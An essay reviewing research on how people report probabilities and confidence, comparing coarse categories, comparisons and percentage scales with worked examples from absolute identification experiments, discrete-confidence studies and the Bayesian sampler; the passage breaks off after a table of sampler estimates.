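# Asking people for coarse or numerical beliefs: the evidence on human judgement and response formats

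## What does it mean to ask someone for a coarse belief?

Belief elicitation means asking people how likely they think something is, or how sure they are of an answer, in a form that someone else can use. Central banks do it in household surveys, and machine-learning developers do it when they ask people to label data and flag the labels they doubt. Some question writers ask for a percentage. Others offer a few ordered options, often arguing that people cannot judge more finely than that, and others ask which of two things is more likely.

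Suppose Ana thinks there is a 63 percent chance that a closed bridge will reopen by Friday. If someone asks her for a number from 0 to 100 and she doesn't round her answer to 60 or 65, the asker learns her belief to within a point. The asker still doesn't learn how firmly she holds it, because she could say 63 based on the construction schedule or on a hunch.

Now suppose the asker offers five levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", each covering 20 points. Ana picks "likely", which covers 60 to 80. The asker can no longer tell her from someone at 79, though he can tell her from someone at 57, who is much closer to her. Even that distinction is reliable only if Ana and the asker put the boundaries in the same places, which the words alone do not guarantee.

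Or the asker might want to know whether the bridge reopening is more likely than the local team winning on Saturday. Ana says it is, but her answer doesn't tell him how likely she thinks either event is. She might put the match at 62 percent or at 5 percent. A comparison is more informative when the other event has a known probability. If Ana thinks the bridge reopening is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which half the balls are red, her belief is above 50 percent. Seven such questions with well-chosen urns would be enough to find her belief to within a percentage point, provided she gets every one right.

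Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) note in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that a score can take 100 values, while a comparison of two items yields a single bit of information. By the same measure, an answer on a five-level scale carries at most about 2.3 bits, and one on a hundred-value scale about 6.6. A person reaches these maximums only by using every answer equally often and never making a mistake.

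### Terms, and how to score an answer

A *belief*, or degree of belief, is how likely a person thinks a statement is, modelled as a probability between 0 and 1. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) define a worker's confidence in an answer as the probability she gives to its being correct. (With only two possible answers, her confidence in the one she favours is at least one half.) A *numerical answer* gives the belief as a number on a fine scale. A *coarse* or *quantised* answer picks one of a few levels, each covering a range of beliefs. A coarse answer about a single item, such as "likely", is an *ordered category*. A *comparison* says which of two items is greater, better or more likely. Researchers call both ordered categories and comparisons *ordinal* because they give order but not distance, so the term can be ambiguous.

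Two measures of forecast quality recur in this literature. A forecaster has good *calibration* if the events she calls 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time, and likewise for the other numbers she uses. Checking this takes many events. Calibration alone isn't very useful, because someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* can be calculated for a single event. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the bridge reopens, Ana's 63 percent scores (0.63 − 1)² = 0.137. If it stays shut, she scores 0.63² = 0.397. If 63 percent is the right probability for events like this one, she will average 0.233, only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone always scores by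 saying 50 percent to everything.

To give "likely" a Brier score, the asker first has to turn it into a number. If they use 0.70, the middle of the level, the score is 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. A single comparison has no Brier score, and the asker would first have to combine many comparisons into a scale.

### Three places where coarseness can lie

Suppose Ana's answers to many questions take only a handful of values. Her *perception of the evidence* might be coarse, so that when she looks across the river she can tell a lot of scaffolding from a little, but nothing finer. Her *belief* might be coarse, if she sees every pole but still sorts the matter into "probably", "could go either way" and "probably not". Or only her *report* might be coarse, if she holds a belief of exactly 63 percent but says 60 because it is quicker or because the form has only five boxes.

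The best-known evidence concerns perception. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller concluded that people can reliably sort stimuli such as tones into about seven categories. Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues studied belief without rating scales in *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions* (2020). Their participants made two decisions in a row, and whether the first was correct determined the right answer to the second, so a participant who knew how far to trust the first could do better on the second. People did use their confidence, but a model with a few discrete levels explained their choices better than one with a continuous probability. According to *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, an essay on the same experiment, a single bit, high or low, was enough. This is evidence that confidence itself is coarse, and not only people's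 reports of it, though it comes from perceptual judgements rather than beliefs about bridges or elections.

Much of the modelling of confidence assumes the opposite. The models in *dynConfiR*, a software package for analysing such experiments, treat the observer's inner confidence as continuous and use thresholds to divide it into the levels she reports. On a three-point scale, she reports 2 if her confidence falls between the lower and upper thresholds. These models therefore assume that the levels belong to the report rather than to the confidence itself. Answers on a five-point scale alone can't show which view is right, because they are compatible with both.

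Follow-up questions can help show what people mean by a number. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked 1,255 older Americans without dementia for their percent chance of developing it, then asked whether they meant the number exactly or were rounding or approximating. Those who were rounding or approximating could then give either an exact number or a range. Of the whole sample, 49.2 percent gave a precise probability and 46.5 percent a range, with a median width of 20 points. Of those with a precise probability, 30 percent had rounded it the first time. So two people who both said "50" may have meant different things, one 47 and the other "somewhere between 40 and 60". The classification relies on taking the second answer as the true one, which Giustinelli and her co-authors acknowledge they cannot verify. They also give a more general warning,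 which seems right for any survey, that answering in a format does not show that people's beliefs have that form.

People's reasons for choosing round numbers are mixed too. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, analysed a survey in which the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked households why they had given round probabilities for inflation. Of 2,174 households, 41.1 percent said the round values were their actual expectations, 24.1 percent said they wanted to simplify, and only 14.2 percent said they were uncertain. The response format also affects rounding. In the experiments of *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, people who stated a number favoured round values and gave less varied answers than people who marked a position on a scale.

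### Coarse answers and noisy answers

*Response noise* is variation in a person's answers to the same question that isn't due to a change in the evidence. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review evidence that people's probability judgements of the same event vary between occasions even when they have learned nothing new. They trace noise to sensing, thinking and responding, roughly the same three places where coarseness can occur, and argue that much of it arises in thinking.

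Noise and coarseness can occur separately. Someone who says "70" every time her belief lies between 60 and 80 gives coarse but stable answers. Asking her again gains nothing, so the asker needs finer options or a well-chosen comparison. Someone who says 63 today, 48 tomorrow and 71 the day after is using a fine scale, but her answers are noisy. Asking her again helps, since the average of four independent answers has half the standard deviation of one. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because Sanborn and colleagues find that successive errors tend to resemble one another.

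Offering fewer levels does not remove noise that arises before the report. Suppose Ana's belief varies around 63 with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). With the five levels, she will tick "likely" about 57 percent of the time and the level below it about 37 percent of the time, because 63 is close to the boundary between them. Consistency is also a poor goal by itself, because a form with only one option would get perfectly consistent answers that carry no information about what people believe.

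### Shah and Zhou's case for coarse questions

*Double or Nothing* is about crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of people label data online for small payments. A worker sees a photograph and decides whether it shows the Golden Gate Bridge. She can also say she is not sure or, in a finer version, choose between degrees such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure". A payment rule rewards her for picking the level that matches her belief.

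Shah and Zhou explain why they ask for levels in a short discussion of their modelling assumptions. One reason they give for not asking for a precise value is that workers have only "noisy or granular estimates of their own beliefs". They also cite psychological research on the coarseness of perception and processing, including Miller's paper, and take this to establish that people are more comfortable giving quantised responses. In support, they cite experiments in which people were more consistent when comparing pairs of items than when giving numbers.

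Their theorems assume that a worker knows her belief exactly and that the designer sets the thresholds, so they do not depend on this reasoning. Shah and Zhou leave the number of levels open, noting that more levels would give more information about beliefs but also more noise. The reasoning is common, though, and worth testing. It makes three claims: that people can distinguish only a few levels, that their beliefs are therefore coarse, and that coarse questions therefore get better data.

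Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) make the step from perception to belief explicit in a companion paper, *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*. They wanted to pay workers to tick every option they thought possible, but proved that no payment rule can guarantee this. To get round the result, they cited Miller's seven states and assumed "coarse beliefs", meaning that a worker gives each option either zero probability or more than some fixed minimum. This is a much weaker kind of coarseness than seven levels, because with a minimum of 5 percent a worker could still give an option a probability of 63 percent, or 63.1 percent.

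Coarse perception does not have to produce coarse belief. If Ana can distinguish three amounts of scaffolding and three levels of activity on the site, she can base her belief on nine combinations of the two. If she reads that 63 of the last 100 such repairs finished on time, she can arrive at a belief of 63 percent without any fine perception.

Coarse beliefs are not by themselves a reason to ask coarse questions. Suppose Ana's degrees of belief are only ever 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. A percentage question lets her report each of these exactly. Five boxes can at best do as well, and they do worse if two of these degrees fall in the same box. Boxes might still be better because they reduce noise or effort, or because different people use them more alike, but those advantages could exist even if beliefs were perfectly fine-grained.

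Designers still reason in a similar way. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) avoids numerical estimates on the grounds that people are poorly calibrated. Its 480 annotators (people who label data) instead answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each digit that an image might show. But poor calibration is a different fault from coarseness or noise. An overconfident annotator may say "Yes" too readily, just as she may say "95 percent" too readily. If she gives numbers, a designer who knows some of the true answers can at least measure her overconfidence and correct for it.

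The consistency result comes from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), in which some workers compared pairs of items and others gave single items a numerical score. It doesn't cover answers like "moderately sure", which put a single item in an ordered category. To choose that category, a worker has to judge her belief against her own standard of what "moderately" means, much as she would with a number. In a comparison, the other item is the standard, so it doesn't matter whether the rater is generous or severe. These habits still affect ordered categories, because a generous rater can pick a higher one.

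Shah and Zhou could reply that numbers are noisy because they are so fine-grained, whereas a confidence level and a comparison both have few possible answers. They may be right, but Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people do not compare two items by scoring each and checking which score is higher. That explanation gives no reason to expect the same benefit from confidence levels. The experiment had only two groups of workers, and distinguishing the explanations would require a third that sorted the same items into a few ordered levels.

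*Correction: in the paragraph on Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, the last sentence should begin "Their more general warning applies to any survey".*

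## How many levels can people tell apart on one dimension?

The figure of about seven categories comes from experiments in *absolute identification*, in which people identify stimuli from a known set one at a time, without another stimulus for comparison. Miller reviewed these experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956).

An experimenter chooses stimuli that differ in only one respect, such as tones of different pitch, and numbers them from lowest to highest. The listener learns which number goes with which tone. The experimenter plays one of the tones at random, the listener says which number she thinks it is, and the experimenter tells her the right number before playing the next. She can take as long as she likes. After many trials, the experimenter counts how often each tone got each number, then repeats the test with a larger set to see how many tones there are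 when she starts to confuse them.

### Transmitted information

Percentage correct is a poor way to compare sets of different sizes. A listener who gets half of 14 tones right has done well, while one who gets half of two tones right may be guessing. Researchers instead use *transmitted information*, which measures how much the answers reveal about the stimuli. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, two bits a choice among four, and three bits a choice among eight. If p(s) is the share of trials with stimulus s, p(r) the share with answer r, and p(s, r) the share with both, then the transmitted information is

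T = Σ p(s, r) × log₂ [ p(s, r) / ( p(s) × p(r) ) ]

where the sum covers every pair of stimulus and answer that occurs. Take these invented results for four tones, each played 20 times:

| Tone played | Answer "1" | Answer "2" | Answer "3" | Answer "4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The listener heard tone 1 and answered "1" on 18 of the 80 trials, so p(s, r) is 0.225. Both p(s) and p(r) are 0.25, because each tone came up 20 times and she used each answer 20 times. The ratio is 0.225 / 0.0625 = 3.6, its logarithm is 1.85, and this cell adds 0.225 × 1.85 = 0.416 bits. Each cell with 16 trials adds 0.336 bits. Each cell with 2 trials subtracts 0.033 bits, because she made those mistakes less often than random answers would have produced them. The total is about 1.3 bits, compared with 2 for perfect answers.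 She got 85 percent of the tones right but transmitted only 65 percent of the available information, as much as if she had identified two or three tones without error.

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) note in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that the measure captures only how closely stimuli and answers go together. It doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a listener who consistently numbered the tones in reverse order would get every one wrong and still transmit two bits.

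It also can't separate coarseness from noise. A listener with coarse hearing might be unable to tell tone 1 from tone 2, or tone 3 from tone 4, but never confuse a tone in one pair with a tone in the other. She would transmit exactly one bit. The listener in the table usually identifies each tone correctly but sometimes mistakes it for a neighbour, which is what a fine but noisy sense of pitch would produce. When researchers convert bits into "about six levels", they mean that a person's answers are as informative as six perfect categories would be, even if she doesn't have six categories in her head.

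### What Miller found, and what he said about seven

Miller first discusses data from Irwin Pollack, who used sets of 2 to 14 tones, spaced in equal ratios from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Transmitted information rose with the size of the set to about 2 bits and then levelled off near 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. Identifying all 14 without error would transmit 3.8 bits.

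Spreading the tones over a wider range made little difference to the number that listeners could identify. When Pollack combined two sets, listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another could not identify all ten together.

Other senses gave similar figures. Stewart and colleagues list slightly lower values for the same experiments, which doesn't change the picture.

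| What people judged | Bits in Miller | Roughly how many levels | Bits in Stewart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 10 | 3.2 |

Across all the dimensions he covered, Miller calculated that people could tell apart a mean of about 6.5 levels (2.6 bits), with a range from 3 to 15. He thought this range remarkably narrow, but it is still wide enough to matter when choosing how many boxes to put on a form.

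The limit applies to stimuli that vary in one respect. People recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which differ in many respects at once, and Miller gathered the available evidence on stimuli that vary in only a few. People who judged the position of a dot in a square transmitted 4.6 bits, more than the 3.25 bits for a pointer on a line but less than double. When people judged pitch and loudness together, they transmitted 3.1 bits, less than the 4.8 bits from adding the separate limits. Pollack and a colleague varied six features of a sound, each with five possible values, giving 15,625 different sounds. Listeners rated each feature separately and transmitted 7.2 bits in total, equivalent to identifying about 150 sounds without error. They averaged only 1.2 bits per feature, slightly more than the 1 bit needed to tell high from low.

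Extra features helped people tell stimuli apart even when the features were redundant. Charles Eriksen varied size, brightness and hue together, so that any one of them was enough to identify the stimulus. People transmitted 4.1 bits, compared with an average of 2.7 bits when only one feature varied.

Miller was more cautious about the number seven than his title suggests. He proposed that people can identify somewhere around seven levels of a one-dimensional stimulus, and left open whether learning or the nervous system sets the limit. He called it a fundamental mistake to equate this limit with the roughly seven items that people can hold in immediate memory. People can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, but they can also repeat about five words drawn from a list of 1,000, which carry some 50 bits. Memory span therefore depends on the number of items rather than the number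 of bits, which is what limits identification. Miller remarked that Pollack's results made seven-point rating scales look fairly sensible, "at least for pitches". He reviewed no experiments on confidence or probability.

### Naming a level and hearing a difference

People do much better when they have something to compare with. In an identification experiment by Stewart and colleagues with ten tones, only 1.2 percent of participants' answers placed a tone above the previous one when it was lower, or below it when it was higher.

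Psychologists measure how fine such comparisons are by the *discrimination threshold*, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. Drawing on earlier reviews, Stewart and colleagues report that people's numerical estimates of stimuli typically vary about 100 times as much as their threshold discriminations of the same stimuli. A person can therefore sense many more differences along a dimension than the five or six levels she can name.

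Gordon Brown, Ian Neath and Nick Chater found that listeners made nearly the same pattern of errors on a set of tones running from 420 to 563 cycles per second as on a more widely spaced set running from 363 to 652. This suggests that the limit isn't in the ear. Other experimenters found that people can tell two neighbouring stimuli apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the experiment, but confuse them when the set is larger. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* reports a consistent result for line lengths, where the psychological distance between lines, estimated with a model of how similar people find them, shrank as the number of lines to identify increased.

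Some theorists still attribute the limit to perception, assuming that perceptual noise grows as the range of stimuli widens. Stewart and colleagues think it simpler to attribute it to judgement, because otherwise sight, hearing and taste would all need to have the same limitation. That argument is reasonable but not decisive. Either way, people struggle to name a level without a reference, even when they can easily hear every difference in the set.

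### Why naming is hard

In a 1994 review in *Psychological Review*, Richard Shiffrin and Robert Nosofsky concluded that nobody had a unified explanation of the main findings. One finding is that people identify the stimuli at the ends of the range best. This is partly because a listener can mistake the lowest tone only for a higher one, but can mistake a middle tone for a higher or lower one. Correcting for this removes much of the advantage. Researchers have also proposed that people use the two ends as anchors and count steps from them with an imprecise unit, so errors build up towards the middle.

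People's answers also lean towards the previous stimulus and, more weakly, away from earlier ones. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind.

Their *relative judgement model* explains both findings without assuming that people remember how each tone sounds. The listener hears how far the new tone lies from the last one. This difference is D = A × ln(X / X′), where X and X′ are the frequencies of the new tone and the last one and A is a constant. Traces of earlier differences contaminate D, which produces the pull from previous trials. The listener then converts D into steps and adds them to the number that the experimenter gave for the last tone:

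answer = last number + D / λ + ρ × noise

Here λ is her idea of how large one step is, and ρ is the number of answers she could still give. With ten tones, if the previous tone was number 4 and the new one is higher, six answers remain, from 5 to 10. If the previous tone was number 6, four remain. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, her answer has a standard deviation of 0.6 steps in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If an error of more than half a step produces a wrong answer, and nothing else interferes, she will be wrong about 40 percent of the time after tone 4 and about 21 percent of the time after tone 6.

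This also helps to explain why listeners do better with tones at the ends of the range. A listener has an average of 4.6 answers to choose from when she hears tone 1 of ten, and 6.6 when she hears tone 5, averaging over all possible previous tones.

An experiment by Stewart and Chater is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge each sound on its own. People had to identify eight levels of loudness, with each sound played at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the sound changed from tone to hiss or back, the previous sound had less influence on the answer and people became less accurate, as they would if they had been relying on a comparison between the two sounds. If the previous sound had merely distorted their answers, they should have become more accurate.

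Scott Brown, Anthony Marley and Yves Lacouture found that people are more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, and argued that the model can't account for this without failing elsewhere. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that it can if its parameters are estimated from individual trials, but conceded that it underestimates the effect. The two experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* also count against a role for relative judgement. People evidently retain something from earlier sessions too, because when Lawrence Ward and Gregory Lockhead shifted the loudness of a whole set from one day to the next, answers leaned towards the previous day's numbering. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accept that people need long-term knowledge of the categories when the stimuli are unevenly spaced,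 but argue that this needn't be a stored link between each magnitude and its label. A purely relative account looks too strong, but the influence of the previous item is well established whichever model is right.

### Can practice raise the limit?

For decades, practice seemed to hardly improve people's ability to tell apart levels on one dimension. In an experiment with six stimuli, 12,000 trials and payment for good performance, accuracy improved by only 8.5 percent. Nosofsky practised identifying tones in a soundproof booth for days and barely improved.

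People with absolute pitch were a known exception. Miller wrote that some can identify 50 or 60 pitches, but he couldn't explain it. Hsieh and Saberi (2007), in *Temporal integration in absolute identification of musical pitch*, tested six musicians with absolute pitch on 60 tones covering five octaves, with no reference sound, feedback or practice. The musicians chose among only 12 answers, so each answer could carry at most 3.6 bits.

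Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues found in 2004 that practice also helped more ordinary observers, at least with line lengths. Three people, including two of the researchers, practised identifying 30 lengths, and their average accuracy rose from 42 to 70 percent. With 20 lengths, one person became nearly perfect within four sessions. Perfect identification of 20 lengths requires 4.3 bits of information, more than any one-dimensional limit in Miller's review.

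Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, tested whether this depended on unusual participants or an unusual procedure. They paid 12 people to identify 30 lines over ten sessions, with about 200 presentations of each line. Half had two attempts per presentation, as in Rouder's experiment, and half had the usual one. The two-attempt group gained 0.84 bits and the one-attempt group gained 0.76. A gain of 0.84 bits multiplies the effective number of levels by about 1.8.

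People might have been comparing the lines with the edge of the screen, so Dodds and colleagues tested another six participants in a dark room. The researchers replaced the lines with pairs of dots, covered the edges of the monitor and hid the response buttons while the dots were visible. These participants learned more slowly but still gained 0.55 bits, and they too were still improving when the experiment ended.

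Dodds and colleagues suspect that earlier experimenters saw so little learning because they used too few stimuli, or stimuli that were too hard to tell apart. In an earlier experiment of their own with 16 tones or 16 lines, people improved at first and then levelled off, and those who practised with lines ended up better. Across their later experiments, people who started well also improved more (a correlation of 0.57), but this is based on only 18 people, and motivation could explain both the good start and the improvement. The gains themselves are better established, and they make it difficult to treat seven, or any other number, as a fixed property of human judgement. Nothing here suggests, though, that people could do as well without practice.

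### From tones to beliefs

People might judge confidence as they judge loudness, by attaching a number to a single feeling that varies in strength. If so, their answers should transmit only a few bits, they should be most consistent near the ends of the scale, and each answer should be biased towards the previous one. These are predictions, since none of the experiments above asked people about their beliefs.

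A probability scale also has landmarks that most tones lack. People already know that 0 means impossible, 100 means certain and 50 means as likely as not. The closest perceptual case is an experiment in which Harold Hake and Wendell Garner showed people a pointer between two marks and asked for its position. People transmitted 3.25 bits. When another pair of researchers gave people a longer look, the figure rose to 3.9 bits, or about 15 positions, the highest that Miller knew of for a single dimension. The visible end marks may explain the high figure, but the experiments didn't include a pointer without them.

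Pollack's listeners could tell apart five high tones or five low ones, but not all ten together. Similarly, even if people can tell apart ten levels below 50 percent and ten above it, they may not be able to tell apart all twenty. We would need evidence from probability judgements to know whether 50 percent works as an anchor that sharpens judgement on either side.

In one version of Hake and Garner's experiment, people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, even though the pointer appeared at only 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions. In the other version, they could give only the positions in use. Their answers transmitted almost exactly the same amount of information in both versions. Five response options would have limited them to 2.3 bits, well below what they achieved. So even if beliefs were as hard to identify as pointer positions, that alone would be no reason to replace a percentage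 scale with five options.

Beliefs are also based on reasons, and Ana can combine several coarse impressions into a finer belief. The experiments with several features support this, even for reasons that largely agree. But Pollack's listeners rated each feature separately, whereas Ana has to combine her impressions into one probability, and she could lose information in doing so.

To count levels of belief, researchers have to infer them from something else that people do, as Lisi and colleagues did with pairs of linked decisions. Repeating Pollack's experiment with beliefs would not work, because Pollack knew which tone had just sounded, while nobody can check Ana's answer against her actual belief. A researcher could instead measure how much information her answers give about events, but that would not show how many levels she has. Whether the bridge reopens by Friday is a yes-or-no question,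 so her answers can give at most one bit of information about it, however finely she judges it.

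## Are degrees of belief themselves coarse?

Neither percentage answers nor answers on a five-point scale can settle whether degrees of belief are themselves coarse. People may round fine beliefs, which makes them look coarse. Someone with only three levels of belief may pick a slightly different number for the same level each time and so appear to use the whole percentage scale.

Choices can reveal more than reports. If Ana would wait for the bridge at 63 percent but book a ferry at 57, she must be able to distinguish the two. But waiting in both cases wouldn't show that she can't, since the difference may just be too small to change her plans.

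### Using confidence in one decision to make another

Lisi and colleagues designed their pairs of linked decisions so that confidence would affect a choice. Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo (2016) described an early version in *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete*. A participant judged whether a signal was above or below a reference value, then did the same for a second signal. The second signal was always above the reference if her first answer was right, and always below it if her first answer was wrong. She knew this rule but had to rely on her own confidence to guess whether she had been right.

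An ideal Bayesian would use her confidence in the first answer, c, as the probability that the second signal is above the reference. She would then weigh this against what she sees, and answer "above" whenever

(likelihood of what she sees if the signal is below) / (likelihood if it is above) < c / (1 − c)

If she is 80 percent sure of her first answer, the right-hand side is 4. Suppose the second signal looks slightly low, so that what she sees is twice as likely if the signal is below the reference as if it is above. She should still answer "above", because 2 is less than 4. If she is only 60 percent sure, the right-hand side is 1.5 and she should answer "below". Any change in her confidence, however small, moves the point where she should switch.

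In the discrete model, a person has only a few switching points. They note how far the first signal seemed to be from the reference, sort that impression into a level such as "low" or "high", and use that level's switching point. Someone with two levels might switch at 4 whether they are 75 or 95 percent confident, although the ideal switching points are 3 and 19.

In an early version of the study with nine participants, Gorea and colleagues found that a model with two or three levels of confidence predicted behaviour better than the Bayesian model did. Tests on simulated data showed that their analysis could distinguish the two models. One of the researchers recounts in *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions* that, late in the revision of the full paper, they noticed a flaw and had to collect more data. The final study again favoured discrete levels,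 and two were enough to explain participants' behaviour. But people may have more than two levels even if two are enough to explain what they do in one task.

The winning model differs from the Bayesian one in more than its number of levels. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, classify it as a model of evidence strength, in which confidence depends on a single estimate of how strong the evidence was. The Bayesian model computes the probability of being correct from all the possible states of the signal. Either difference could help explain why the discrete model won, and Lisi and colleagues suggest that confidence might rest on single estimates.

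People might also have finely graded confidence but make too little use of it. Suppose someone takes the square root of the odds before applying them to her second decision. Confidence of 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) then affects her choice as if it were 75 percent (3 to 1), and confidence of 60 percent as if it were about 55 percent. Her switching point moves less than it should, much as it would if she had two confidence levels fairly close together.

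There is good evidence that people underuse their confidence in this way. Constant, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, gave 21 people a task with the same rule. Participants judged whether a flock of moving dots was heading left or right. If they judged the first flock correctly, the second always went right. They used the rule, because with the hardest stimuli they got 71 percent of second decisions correct and 63 percent of first decisions. But when the researchers held the total information constant, participants did 2 or 3 points worse if more of it came from the first flock.

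Participants also rated their confidence in the second decision, and they used the information from the first flock better in these ratings than in the decisions themselves. So some of what they knew about their first answer was still available to them but didn't affect their choice. In another experiment, Constant and colleagues replaced the first decision with a cue about which direction was more likely, and people underused that too. The underuse therefore seems to come at least partly from how people combine a prior probability with new evidence. Inferring confidence from a linked decision may make it look cruder than it is.

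### Gambles with roulette wheels

Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain*, looked for discrete levels of probability in people's bets. On each trial, a participant saw a single roulette wheel and a pair of wheels, all partly gold, and bet either that the single wheel would stop on gold or that both wheels in the pair would. The computer adjusted the single wheel after each choice to find the probability of gold, r, at which the participant was equally willing to take either bet. If the wheels in the pair were 58 and 47 percent gold, a perfect judge would be indifferent at r = 0.27, the product of the two.

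Real participants distort probabilities, so the model first applies a standard curve to each wheel in the pair:

w(x) = exp(−δ × (−ln x)^γ)

Here x is the wheel's true probability, and δ and γ set the shape of the curve for each person. The model then rounds w(x) to one of 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels. Its prediction for r is the product of the rounded values for the two wheels. With n = 4 there are 16 levels, each covering 6.25 percentage points of w(x). Because the curve bends, these levels can cover unequal ranges of the true probability.

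Two experiments used pairs of wheels, with 12 and 15 combinations, and a third used sets of three wheels, with 20 combinations. Each participant made 50 choices per combination, for up to 1,000 in total. Tee and Taylor excluded 12 results from people who repeatedly valued a combination more highly than one of its own wheels. A model with 16 levels fitted best for 59 of the remaining 76 results.

Even 16 levels would be too many for a five-point scale to capture, but the evidence for that number has several weaknesses. The 59 are people for whom allowing the number of levels to vary did not improve the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. Tee and Taylor introduced the fixed 16-level model after seeing that 16 was the most common best fit in their first experiment. They also simulated a participant with about a million levels, and their analysis estimated between 32 and 512. The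 estimate was never 16 in 100 attempts, which is reassuring. But the analysis can find a limited number of levels where there is practically no limit, so the argument depends on telling 16 levels apart from 32 or more.

The simulation shows that the assumed kind of noise does not make a participant with a continuous curve look like one with 16 levels. It doesn't cover continuous curves of a different shape, which a staircase might happen to fit better. In the second experiment, the wheels in the pairs had only ten different probabilities, all at least 5 points apart, so the flat stretches in people's curves come mostly from the fitted model. A more direct test would show people two wheels within the same supposed level and check whether they treated both alike.

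The model also rounds the probabilities for the wheels in the pair but not for the single wheel, which is an odd assumption if the brain rounds probabilities in general. And people had to judge the gold areas by eye, so any levels might come from a limit on perceiving area, like the limit on naming pointer positions. If so, we would learn little from them about a probability that Ana reached by reasoning.

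Tee and Taylor go further and suggest that people treat a 1, 5 or 10 percent risk of engine failure alike, because they would refuse to fly at any of those risks. But someone who would refuse all three flights could still pick the 1 percent flight if she had to take one.

### Estimates that move in jumps

*Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2017) reports an experiment on how people revise a probability. Participants watched coloured rings being drawn from a box and used a slider to estimate the share of one colour, while the true share changed from time to time. A Bayesian would adjust her estimate slightly after nearly every ring. Participants instead left the slider alone for a while and then moved it, sometimes a lot and sometimes only a little. They also preferred round numbers, even when choosing one took more effort.

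Someone can revise a belief in jumps and still have many possible levels of belief. Ana could check on the bridge once a week and move from 63.1 to 64.7 percent. The small adjustments that Khaw and colleagues observed are evidence against a few widely spaced levels, because someone with such levels could move only by large amounts.

The jumps in people's answers may not come from jumps in their beliefs. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, noticed that participants in several of these experiments had to drag the slider to change their estimate but could repeat it with one click. The true share in the experiment by Khaw and her co-authors also changed in steps, so the steps in the answers might partly reflect that. Forsgren and his co-authors therefore made the share rise and fall smoothly, and asked 60 people to track it over 2,000 draws. Half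 had to drag the slider, while for the others it followed the mouse. Half of each group knew that the contents of the box might change.

| Average number of draws between changes of estimate | Not told the box might change | Told it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Slider had to be dragged | 39.6 | 10.1 |
| Slider followed the mouse | 7.9 | 5.0 |

Participants in both groups waited less before moving the slider when it was easier to move, and some of the most accurate ones changed their estimates often. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that people keep a private estimate and decide separately when to update their answer to match it. This seems a better explanation than discrete beliefs, since the effort of moving a slider shouldn't change how many levels of belief a person has. Participants still waited five draws on average in the easiest condition, perhaps because their beliefs hadn't changed,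 or because one more ring changed them too little to bother moving the slider.

### How a few levels could arise

Even without decisive evidence for levels, there are plausible reasons why people might have them. One is that they judge probability from a handful of cases. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, imagine a visitor to a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stick. She remembers earlier throws or pictures new ones, and counts how many succeed. If she simply used the share of successes, a single imagined hit would make her certain. The Bayesian sampler avoids this by adding a small number, β, to the count on each side:

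estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of cases she considers. The value of β reflects what she expects of probabilities in general before she considers any cases, and a larger β pulls her estimate closer to 50 percent. With β = 0 the formula gives the share of successes, and with β = 1 she treats all probabilities as equally likely beforehand. To get one possible value of β, Zhu and his co-authors combined counts of phrases such as "fair chance" in a large collection of British texts with people's numerical readings of those phrases, and found that β = 0.27 fitted best.

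If Ana imagines the bridge repair five times, she can reach only six estimates, in percent:

| Times the bridge reopens by Friday | β = 0 | β = 0.27 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 29 |
| 2 | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| 3 | 60 | 59 | 57 |
| 4 | 80 | 77 | 71 |
| 5 | 100 | 95 | 86 |

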